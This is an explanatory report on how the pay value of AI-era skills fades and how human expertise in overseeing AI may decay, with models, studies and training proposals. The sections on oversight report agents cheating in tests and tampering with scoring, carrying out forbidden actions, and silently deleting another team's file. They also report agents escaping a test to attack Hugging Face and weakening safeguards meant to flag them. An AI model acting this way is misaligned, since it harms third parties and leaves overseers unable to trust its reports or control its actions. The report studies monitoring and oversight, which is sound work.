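Suppose the full rate is $100 a day and a beginner earns $60. Someone who starts in a healthy skill earns $60 a day in the first period and $100 in the second. Someone who starts in a dying one earns $60 in both. If she values next period's money at 90% of today's, the missing $40 is worth $36 to her now. The dying skill therefore has to pay a beginner $96 to attract her, which means a full rate of $160. In general, with β as the value she puts on next period's money, the ratio between the two full rates is

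dying rate / healthy rate = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

An experienced worker, by contrast, earns $100 where she is and would earn only $60 as a beginner elsewhere, so she may stay even if her pay is cut by up to 40%. The model therefore predicts that pay in the dying skill rises after a small fall in demand, as long as employers still need some beginners, but can drop after a large fall that leaves them needing none, until the experienced workers are ready to leave as well.

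Horton and Tambe think Flash was closer to the small-fall case. Although demand fell by 80%, the fall took five years, which gave beginners time to choose something else and experienced developers time to retrain. Pay might have dropped if all the jobs had disappeared in a month.

The developers' bids for work support this explanation. After the letter, younger developers asked for more money for Flash projects than for other projects. The difference was smaller among older developers, who had fewer years left to use a new skill. In the survey, developers reported lowering their bids by about 40% on average for work in a skill they were still learning, in effect giving up pay for the chance to learn.

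The 2025 journal version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* describes a skill's future value as a kind of compensation that doesn't show up in wages. Horton and Tambe (2025) conclude that employers can't expect to find cheap labour by sticking with an old technology, and suggest that older workers may be a good match for jobs that use it. Pay for a dying skill can stay high for years, as it has for COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that some organisations still depend on.

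### How long does new work pay extra?

Wage premiums also fade as more people learn a skill. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how quickly this happens across the US economy. The US Census Bureau keeps a list of job titles and adds new ones as they become common, such as "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. The researchers matched this list with job descriptions people wrote on government survey forms between 2011 and 2023.

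About 18% of workers had a job title that the bureau had added since 1970. They earned about 1.8% more than similar workers with older titles in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was largest for the newest titles, especially those linked to new technology. The table gives the premium in log points, which are roughly percentages.

| When the title was added | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
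|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2018 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980 to 2000 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970 to 1980 | About 0 | −1.3 |

The midpoints of the two most recent periods are 19 years apart. If the older titles once paid the same premium as the newest ones do now, that premium halves about every 15 years for technology-linked titles and every 10 or 11 years for the others.

The survey observed all the titles in the same years, so jobs from the 1970s may never have paid a large premium. Autor and colleagues think the premium more likely faded, because the pattern is the same for jobs with and without a link to technology. They can't tell how much of the fading comes from more people learning the skills and how much from falling demand.

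Some workers stay ahead by moving from one new field to the next. Autor and colleagues linked individual people's census records from 1940 and 1950. Of those with a new kind of job in 1940, 19% also had one in 1950, compared with 7% of everyone else. Their 1950 job was often of a different and even newer kind.

In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. They found that the share of jobs associated with a technology that require a college degree falls from 57% when it is new to 34% eighty years later. They attribute the decline to educated workers' advantage in learning unfamiliar technologies, which shrinks as use of a technology becomes standardised. The number of jobs associated with a technology peaks about 35 years after it appears. NBER's *New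 Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) summarises the paper alongside another study.

Occupations can change slowly even when individual techniques last only months. An AI specialist who has kept the same job title since 2000 has probably replaced most of what they knew then.

### Which AI workers resemble Flash developers?

Prompt engineers who can program are the closest match to Flash developers. They have other skills that employers want, and they can learn a successor such as context engineering while they work. They also have less to lose, because most prompting techniques take days or weeks to learn rather than years. In Horton and Tambe's model, y is therefore close to 1, so a beginner earns almost as much as an expert. If y is 0.95 and β is still 0.9, employers have to pay only about 5% extra to attract beginners to a dying skill, and even a sudden collapse in demand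 can cut pay by no more than 5%.

Red-teamers who came from computer security can return to penetration testing. The alternatives are less obvious for people who learned to attack AI models as a hobby.

Annotators vary the most in what other work they can turn to. A lawyer who writes grading rubrics in the evenings can simply stop, but some people took up annotation because AI had already taken over much of their previous work. Katya, the content marketer, couldn't easily go back to marketing. A few days after the client cancelled her first project, she was offered more annotation work, checking chatbots' conversations with users. According to 凤凰网, the offer came on a Sunday evening with an introductory call 45 minutes later, and she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

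Edwin, a Kenyan data worker described in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, had tagged photographs and written prompts for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Employers outside the industry didn't value this experience, so after several years his only options were more jobs in data labelling and AI. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* reports that such jobs are also becoming less secure because outsourcing contracts are getting shorter.

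Flash developers kept their hourly pay because enough of them could leave. If annotators can't leave, employers can cut pay and still fill the jobs, as Mercor did with the people who tagged videos for Meta. Workers with no better option may accept even larger cuts.

These are individual stories, and nobody seems to have measured where most displaced annotators went. Some may have found better jobs and had no reason to talk to a reporter. Combining a large annotation platform's records with later employment data would allow the kind of comparison that Horton and Tambe made for Flash.

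### Is a short-lived skill worth learning?

A skill that loses value quickly can still be a good investment if it is cheap to learn. Suppose a skill currently adds $16,000 a year to pay, a little less than the premium Lightcast found in American job advertisements. If the premium P has a half-life of h years and the interest rate is r, all the future extra pay is worth this much today:

P / (ln 2 / h + r)

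The premium shrinks at a rate of ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 divided by the half-life. With a half-life of 1.5 years and 5% interest, the total is 16,000 / (0.462 + 0.05), or about $31,000. With a half-life of five years, it is about $85,000. If the premium never shrank, the total would be $320,000.

The table shows what the skill would be worth, before any costs, to a learner who could use it on the first day of a course. During a long course, the premium keeps shrinking before she has earned any of it.

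| Length of course | Half-life of 1.5 years | Half-life of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $29,000 | $83,000 |
| One year | $19,000 | $70,000 |
| Two years | $11,000 | $58,000 |

If a learner gives up a job that pays $40,000 a year, six weeks of study costs her about $4,600 in lost pay. That is a good investment whether the skill's half-life is 1.5 years or five. A one-year course costs $40,000 plus fees, so it loses money with the shorter half-life but can pay off with the longer one. A two-year course costs $80,000 and loses money in both cases, unless it also teaches something that lasts longer.

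The $16,000 is probably too high, because advertised premiums partly reflect which jobs mention AI. If the skill adds only $4,000, every amount in the table falls to a quarter of its value. The six-week course would then be worth about $7,000 with the shorter half-life, which is still more than the lost pay. No one-year course would be worth taking.

A premium might also disappear suddenly rather than gradually. If it stays at $16,000 until a new model eliminates it, and its chance of surviving halves every 18 months, the average value is still $31,000. But each learner faces more risk, because half would lose the whole premium within 18 months while a few would keep it for many years.

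Learning on the job usually costs less than studying full time. If a programmer who charges $50 an hour accepts 40% less for 200 hours while he learns, he gives up $4,000 but still earns $6,000. The former Flash developers ranked learning on the job and online forums as the most useful ways to pick up a new technology, and classroom teaching as the least useful. But they were already experienced programmers, and a complete beginner may struggle to find anyone who will pay them to learn.

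### Do schools teach what AI is about to replace?

Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI could push schools towards teaching the skills it makes less valuable. AI tutors are especially good at teaching subjects with clear rules and easily checked answers, such as basic programming, and AI systems are good at doing this work for much the same reason. A school that notices its students learning to code faster, but doesn't foresee that coding will pay less, may spend even more time on coding.

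His model compares a "naive" planner, who values skills at the wages they used to earn, with an "informed" one, who knows how AI will change those wages. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between coding and negotiation, which pay equally well. Students' skill in each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Both planners start with five hours of each.

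AI then makes teaching coding 20% more effective and cuts the pay for coding skill by 30%. The naive planner raises coding time to 5.9 hours, while the informed one lowers it to 4.1. The gap widens as AI improves, because teaching tools get better and pay for coding skill falls further.

Peterson assumes that the fall in wages outweighs the improvement in teaching. If pay fell by only 10% in this example, the informed planner would also increase coding, to 5.4 hours. The naive planner would still teach too much of it, but by a much smaller margin.

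Peterson also considers a case in which pay doesn't rise steadily with skill. A little programming knowledge helps people instruct and check AI tools, and experts can design and supervise complex systems, but people in between may find that AI does most of what they learned. A school that aims for the middle level could waste its students' time, so he suggests teaching everyone the basics and offering a few students a route to expertise. He assumes that people in the middle earn no more than those with basic skills. They might even earn less, although someone with intermediate skills could presumably take a job that needs only basic ones.

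The evidence that AI helps most with teaching the skills it will replace is thin. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and used language models to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. Across 90 skills, the two rankings had a moderate correlation of 0.38, where 1 means identical order. But the survey used a small convenience sample, and the second ranking is based on predictions rather than actual changes in pay. Both rankings may reflect the same popular ideas about what AI does well. Peterson presents the results only as motivation for his model.

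A real school would probably notice if its graduates couldn't find work, and may then correct its mistake, whereas the naive planner keeps using the old wages however far pay falls. The school would lag several years behind the labour market instead of drifting ever further from it. Students can also respond by choosing other subjects, as newcomers did when they avoided Flash. The resulting shortage of graduates could keep wages for a declining skill from falling as far as Peterson assumes, but the model leaves out this effect.

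Updating what schools teach can help, too. Autor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anna Salomons and others, which found that workers did better when vocational courses added new skills, especially in occupations that technology was changing. One of Peterson's proposals is to publish forecasts of how pay for different skills may change, with a range of scenarios instead of a single number. For AI-specific skills, even a good forecast may arrive too late. If a college takes two years to approve a course and students take another year to finish it, a pay premium with a half-life of 1.5 years will have lost three quarters of its value by the time the first students graduate.

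## Do the skills needed to oversee AI fade in the same way?

Some oversight skills fade as models improve. Knowledge of how one particular model misbehaves can go out of date at the next release, but an accountant's knowledge of accounts or a programmer's understanding of code lasts much longer. Oversight expertise may also decline because employers stop paying people to check AI while checking is still worthwhile, or because people who seldom check anything themselves lose the ability or never acquire it.

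### Four layers of expertise

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The employee who oversees the agent needs four things, and each can lose value for a different reason.

| Layer | Example | What makes it lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model's habits | This model marks an invoice as checked when it couldn't open the attachment | A new model |
| Methods of testing | Slipping fake invoices into the queue and counting how many the agent pays | Models that outgrow the test |
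| Knowledge of the field | How real suppliers bill, and what fraud looks like | Changes in law and business, or models that surpass the expert |
| Standing to stop something | Authority to freeze payments during an investigation | Reorganisation and cost-cutting |

Knowledge of a model's habits becomes obsolete fastest, because even closely related models behave differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

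Models also cheat in different ways. In security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions, according to The Decoder. A reviewer who had learned to look for the first pattern could easily miss the second.

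Individual tests also become obsolete quickly, although the methods behind them last longer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are broken. OpenAI had already found fundamental flaws in an older test, SWE-bench Verified. Detailed knowledge of either test has therefore lost much of its value. But OpenAI found the broken tasks by having AI agents and then people check the test, and anyone who can organise such an audit can do the same for the next one.

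Knowledge of the field depends less on which model is in use. One programmer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project with tools he didn't know. He could check that the program behaved correctly, but not the code. Learning the tools would change that, but a new model wouldn't. Before ChatGPT, the pay advantage of American computer science and engineering graduates halved in a little under ten years, which is a rough guide to how long such knowledge lasts.

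Field knowledge can become obsolete much sooner if models overtake the experts. Chess grandmasters can no longer correct an engine's moves, and experts in any field where models become that strong may have to judge the results instead of the reasoning. Judging results is harder when they take years to appear, as with a bridge design or a pension plan.

The authority to stop something doesn't depend on any model, but the other three layers achieve little without it. The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from working, but managers overruled them. A company can remove this authority quickly, for example by setting a deadline that leaves no time for objections. Nobody seems to have measured how often people who oversee AI lose this authority.

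### Why employers may stop paying too early

A reviewer can be worth far more to society than to her employer, because serious errors are rare and other people often bear most of the cost. Let p be the chance per year of a serious error that she would catch, L the total harm it would do, s the share of that harm that falls on her employer, and c her yearly cost. Employing her benefits society as a whole if

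p × L > c

but it benefits the employer only if

p × s × L > c

Suppose she costs $100,000 a year, the error would do $20 million of harm, and the employer would bear a tenth of it. She is worth employing, from society's point of view, until p falls below 0.5%. The employer would do better to dismiss her once p falls below 5%. If better models halve p every year, the period in which checking is worthwhile but doesn't pay lasts log2(10), or about 3.3 years. In general, if p has a half-life of h years, the gap lasts

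h × log2(1/s)

After dismissing the reviewer, the employer may also wrongly conclude that she was unnecessary. If p is 2%, the chance of ten years without a serious error is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so most companies that dismissed their reviewer would hold this belief for a decade.

This example assumes that the harm from each error stays the same. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often. If the harm from each error doubled every time the chance of an error halved, the reviewer's value to society would stay the same.

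Gray Swan's results show that AI agents still need checking. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the share of runs in which they cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, so most of the harm would have fallen on people who had never used the agent.

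An employer is unlikely to overlook cheating in 62.8% of runs, but is more likely to miss it at the lowest rate, 0.8%. A manager who reads 50 random runs from an agent that cheats at that rate has a 67% chance of seeing no cheating, yet the agent would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 runs.

The exact rates are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Agents may also cheat more or less in everyday work than in these scenarios. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

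So far, the leading developers don't seem to be giving up on oversight. Contributions to safety and alignment work at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among the research areas the company tracked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI linked the increase partly to an incident in July, when its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that is right, a public failure can restore demand for oversight, but only after it has harmed someone else.

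Companies that merely use AI may behave differently. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-written code. People tend to overstate their diligence, though, and one interviewee admitted to occasionally passing on AI-written code without adequate review.

Employers may also be unable to tell who is good at checking. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), computer science students built a small web game. Among those who used a coding agent, students with weak programming knowledge produced work about as accurate as that of students with strong knowledge, but understood their own code much less. An employer who saw only the finished programs would have no reason to pay the stronger students more.

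### How much of the checking can AI do?

Checking AI's work won't necessarily be the last job left for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between August and mid-October, the company's coding agents completed, without human help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

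Monitoring a training run resembles oversight because it means watching a long process for signs of trouble. But a high success rate doesn't show that an agent catches most faults. If nine training runs in ten are healthy, a program that always reports "no problem" is right 90% of the time but catches none of the faults. Technical trouble is also probably easier to recognise than a model cheating to get a good score.

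There is a strong case that people no longer need to be able to check AI's work without help. An AI monitor can read every step of every run, which no team of people could do, and it doesn't get bored. AISI used one to look for cheating because it had too many records to read by hand. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division, because they can always use a calculator. On this view, researchers should compare a person who has AI help with AI alone, and it doesn't matter how well the person would do unaided.

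The usual reply is that someone must be able to check the tools that do the checking. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much cheating it missed. NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test records and had people confirm every case of successful cheating the tool reported. Both agencies warn that their tools may have missed some cases.

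AI systems may also alter the tools used to check AI behaviour. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If AI systems can alter the monitoring, a clean report isn't enough to show that they are behaving well.

But checking the monitor doesn't require many people. Suppose experts find 100 cases of cheating by hand and the monitor catches 90 of them. That is enough to estimate that it misses about 10% of such cases, give or take six percentage points, and it can then search millions of runs. However, Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. He instead builds loopholes into a task so that software can detect automatically when an agent uses one.

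Planting loopholes automates part of the work of testing a monitor, but it covers only the kinds of cheating that the designer thought of. The 100 hand-found cases have a similar weakness, because a new form of cheating that neither the experts nor the monitor can recognise won't appear in the estimate of what the monitor misses. The case for AI-assisted checking is therefore convincing for most users, who can rely on a monitor that someone else has tested, but it fails for the much smaller group who test the monitors. Their skill may be hard to maintain because so few people have a reason to practise it.

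### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The idea that automation can weaken the skills needed to supervise it is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described people who monitor automatic machinery in factories and power plants and must take over when it fails. She cited research in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. Such skills deteriorate without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when taking over.

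More reliable machines make this problem worse. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes a 1987 observation by Duncan that operators of a more reliable plant get less practice and face harder problems when they have to step in. Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Catching an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would require that kind of watching. However, her paper argues from earlier research, and it can't show how quickly reviewers of AI would lose their skill.

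In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to retain these skills better.

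This is worrying for AI oversight, which is almost entirely thinking. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots had performed years earlier, so some of the weaknesses may have been there all along. Pilots also learn to fly by hand before they rely on automation, whereas many people who oversee AI in the future will have used it since they were students.

The best-known recent evidence of skill atrophy comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4%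 of 648 in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the researchers didn't assign doctors or periods at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

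The trial's results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, which would be a smaller loss than the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients, so they may have become less attentive whenever it was off, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether and may have readjusted. If so, the Polish result reflects a change of habit more than a lost ability, though a reviewer who relies on an AI monitor every day would be in the Polish doctors' position.

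Colonoscopy also differs from AI oversight because the doctor and the AI look for the same visible object, and a laboratory can examine what the doctor removes. An overseer may have to judge whether an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is honest, which no laboratory test can settle.

**Programmers.** Two experiments tested whether people learn or understand less when AI does the work, not whether they lose skills they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those with AI weren't significantly faster, and Anthropic reports that they averaged 50% on the quiz, versus 67% for the others. The gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out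 of 27, or about 15 percentage points.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to resolve them alone, so they probably learned more. Scores also varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
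|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

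The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. The experiment also covered about an hour of work with one new library, so it can't show what happens to an experienced programmer over five years.

Balepur and colleagues studied something closer to oversight, because some of their students had to understand code that an agent had written. They randomly gave 54 students either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, which left the student to write or adapt the code. Students with the agent built a better game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did only slightly better, although they started from more complete programs. Approving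 an agent's edits evidently taught them less than writing code did. Both groups used GPT-4.1, and a current agent would probably leave even less for the student to do.

Working programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less, read less documentation and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own. If they are right, they still practise some of the skills that oversight requires.

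The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget. None of these studies followed people whose job was to oversee AI, so nobody knows how fast their skills decay.

### Where will future experts learn?

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. Their employers were relying on skills that the next generation would have no chance to learn. AI oversight could have the same problem, because many of the jobs where people might learn it are among the easiest to automate. Annotators learn where a model tends to fail by grading hundreds of answers, and junior testers learn to recognize real faults by working through lists of known ones. Much of this work has already gone to software or established professionals.

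Junior programming jobs may be disappearing too. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

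Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. All three would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same companies, which controls for problems that affect a whole company equally, and they found a similar pattern after excluding technology companies. But companies under pressure often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, and this method can't fully separate that from the effect of AI.

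Other studies found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had barely changed pay or hours by 2024. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption of the American labour market as a whole in 2025. Neither result rules out a fall in hiring among the youngest workers, who are a small part of the workforce. All three studies predate the agents of 2026, which can do far more of a junior programmer's work.

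A graduate who can't find a programming job misses the same years of practice whether the cause is high interest rates or an AI agent doing the work. The cause does matter for predicting whether the jobs will return, since lower interest rates could revive hiring but wouldn't make AI any less capable.

Juniors who do get jobs may learn differently. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues basic questions, such as which library to use. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software. This shift could help oversight, because an AI model is less likely to have this information, but a junior who skips the basics may not understand the answers.

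AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more growths while they used AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they did no better or worse without it than they had before using it.

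A shortage of experts would take years to become visible. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, each of whom needs eight years to become a competent reviewer and then works for another 24, so it has 2,400 reviewers. If it starts taking on only 80 beginners a year, it will still have 2,400 reviewers eight years later. The number will then fall by 20 a year until it reaches 1,920. Hiring more beginners in response would take another eight years to help.

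Current data on AI use would give little warning of a decline in oversight skills. Records of how people use AI at work mostly capture skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are too small to cover a whole workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap." A company could see from its records that its senior programmers were catching the agents' mistakes, but not whether its juniors would ever be able to.

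## How can oversight expertise be kept alive?

Oversight expertise lasts only if experts keep using it and beginners keep learning it. Regular practice and tests with planted errors are fairly cheap and help existing experts keep their skill. Training new experts costs much more, and an employer that stops doing it may not notice a shortage for years. Independent organisations have begun to employ some of these experts, but so far they have put only small teams inside AI companies.

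### Practising without AI

Suppose a team of accountants uses an AI monitor to check the payments that an AI agent makes. One day in ten, the accountants could switch off the monitor and check the payments themselves. Afterwards they could compare their results with the monitor's to see what they had missed. If they worked a fifth as fast without the monitor, the team would check 8% fewer payments overall.

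There is good evidence that people forget skills they don't use. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, people scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower on average, which would put a typical person below about 92% of those who had just finished training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones, as they seem to have done among airline pilots.

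These studies don't show how much practice an overseer of AI would need. Experienced professionals may also forget more slowly than people who have just taken a course, so one day in ten could be too much or too little.

### Planting known errors

Airports already test their baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds pictures of guns and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This gives her practice and shows her employer how much she misses.

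It may also keep her alert, because people are bad at noticing rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The same group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. The practice worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so it probably also causes more false alarms.

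Cheating is a similarly rare target when an AI agent does it in 0.8% of runs. A reviewer who reads 1,000 runs will have about eight real cases to find. Adding 44 fake ones raises the share of runs with cheating to about 5% and gives her only 4% more to read. If she catches 33 of the fakes, her catch rate is about 75%, give or take 13 percentage points. If she also finds six real cases, there were probably about eight in total.

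The accuracy of this estimate depends on the quality of the fakes. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and the fakes cover only known kinds of cheating. Someone also has to write new fakes as models change, and remove them after review so that the company doesn't pay a fake invoice.

### Rotation and competitions

An employer can also rotate people between building AI systems and checking them. An engineer might build agents for nine months, then spend three months checking another team's. Building should teach her where agents tend to fail. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from programmers who were better at finding errors after learning a new library without AI. Rotation reduces output somewhat each time people switch roles. A reviewer may also be reluctant to delay a product if she will soon join the team that built it.

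Competitions give people a reason to practise a skill that no employer will pay for full time. They can be very cheap to run, as prizes in the 2025 contest to attack AI agents came to about $86 per contestant. A similar contest could reward checking agents' work instead. The organisers would give everyone the same records of that work, with known faults hidden in them, and score contestants on both the faults they found and the false alarms they raised. However, few people can live on prize money, so competitions are better for finding skilled people than for supporting them.

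### Apprenticeships and the delayed shortage

None of these methods replaces experts who leave, but paid apprenticeships could. A beginner does work that an AI system might do more cheaply, and an expert corrects her. The employer pays for skill she may take to a competitor as soon as she qualifies, so it has little reason to train as many people as the profession needs.

Governments can share the cost, as they do in medicine. US federal and state programmes spent more than $16 billion on training junior doctors in 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office.

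Suppose a country needs 100 oversight experts and 15% of them leave each year. Fifteen people then have to qualify annually. If training takes three years and 30% of trainees drop out, the number who must start each year is

15 / 0.7 ≈ 21

If each trainee costs $80,000 a year and dropouts leave halfway through, each new expert costs about $290,000. That doesn't include the time experts spend teaching.

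Now suppose AI becomes good at the beginners' tasks, and employers take on no trainees for two years.

| Year | Trainees who start | Trainees who qualify | Experts at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 100 |
| 4 | 21 | 0 | 85 |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | 72 |
| 6 | 21 | 15 | 76 |
| 10 | 21 | 15 | 88 |

For three years nothing seems wrong, because people who were already in training keep qualifying. The number of experts then falls to 72, and the gap takes more than four years to halve even though recruitment is back to normal.

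Employers who wait for a visible shortage do much worse. If they start recruiting again only after the number of qualified people has fallen to 85, at the end of year 4, no one new qualifies for four years in a row and the number falls to 52. Employers could spot the problem much earlier by counting trainees, since that number drops in the first year. Nobody seems to publish this count for AI oversight.

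Having fewer experts does no harm if better tools let 72 people do the work of 100. But an employer would have to know that the tools were good enough before it stopped training people, and tests with planted errors are one way to find out.

### Pilots and bomb designers

Aviation and nuclear weapons design both depend on skills that people seldom use. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that pilots were making more mistakes when flying by hand. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often when conditions were suitable.

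The warning was only advice, and in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to know how often pilots followed it. Training rules are stricter. Since 2019, they have required US airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including departures, arrivals and recovery from a stall. These requirements reflect a regulator's view of what is necessary and don't establish how much practice is enough.

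Weapons designers have an even harder problem, because the United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with designers to argue that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Designers had learned to judge which changes to a bomb mattered partly by predicting test results and then checking them against what happened. If nobody designed or tested weapons for long enough, later generations would have to reinvent much of this knowledge.

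The United States lost some of its knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. In the 2000s it needed more Fogbank, a secret material, to refurbish old warheads. The government had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Solving the problem cost about $69 million, according to the Government Accountability Office. Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity that its makers hadn't known was important. Complete records of what they knew would therefore still have left it out.

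The weapons laboratories now rely on computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions. In 2015 Congress set up a programme to give their staff regular practice in designing and making weapons. It is hard to know how well this works, because nobody tests the finished designs.

These precedents are only a partial guide to AI oversight, mainly because AI systems change every few months. A Boeing 747 or a warhead stays much the same for decades, so past practice on it remains useful. Someone who practises on a two-year-old AI model may get better at spotting faults that current models no longer have, so she needs regular access to new models.

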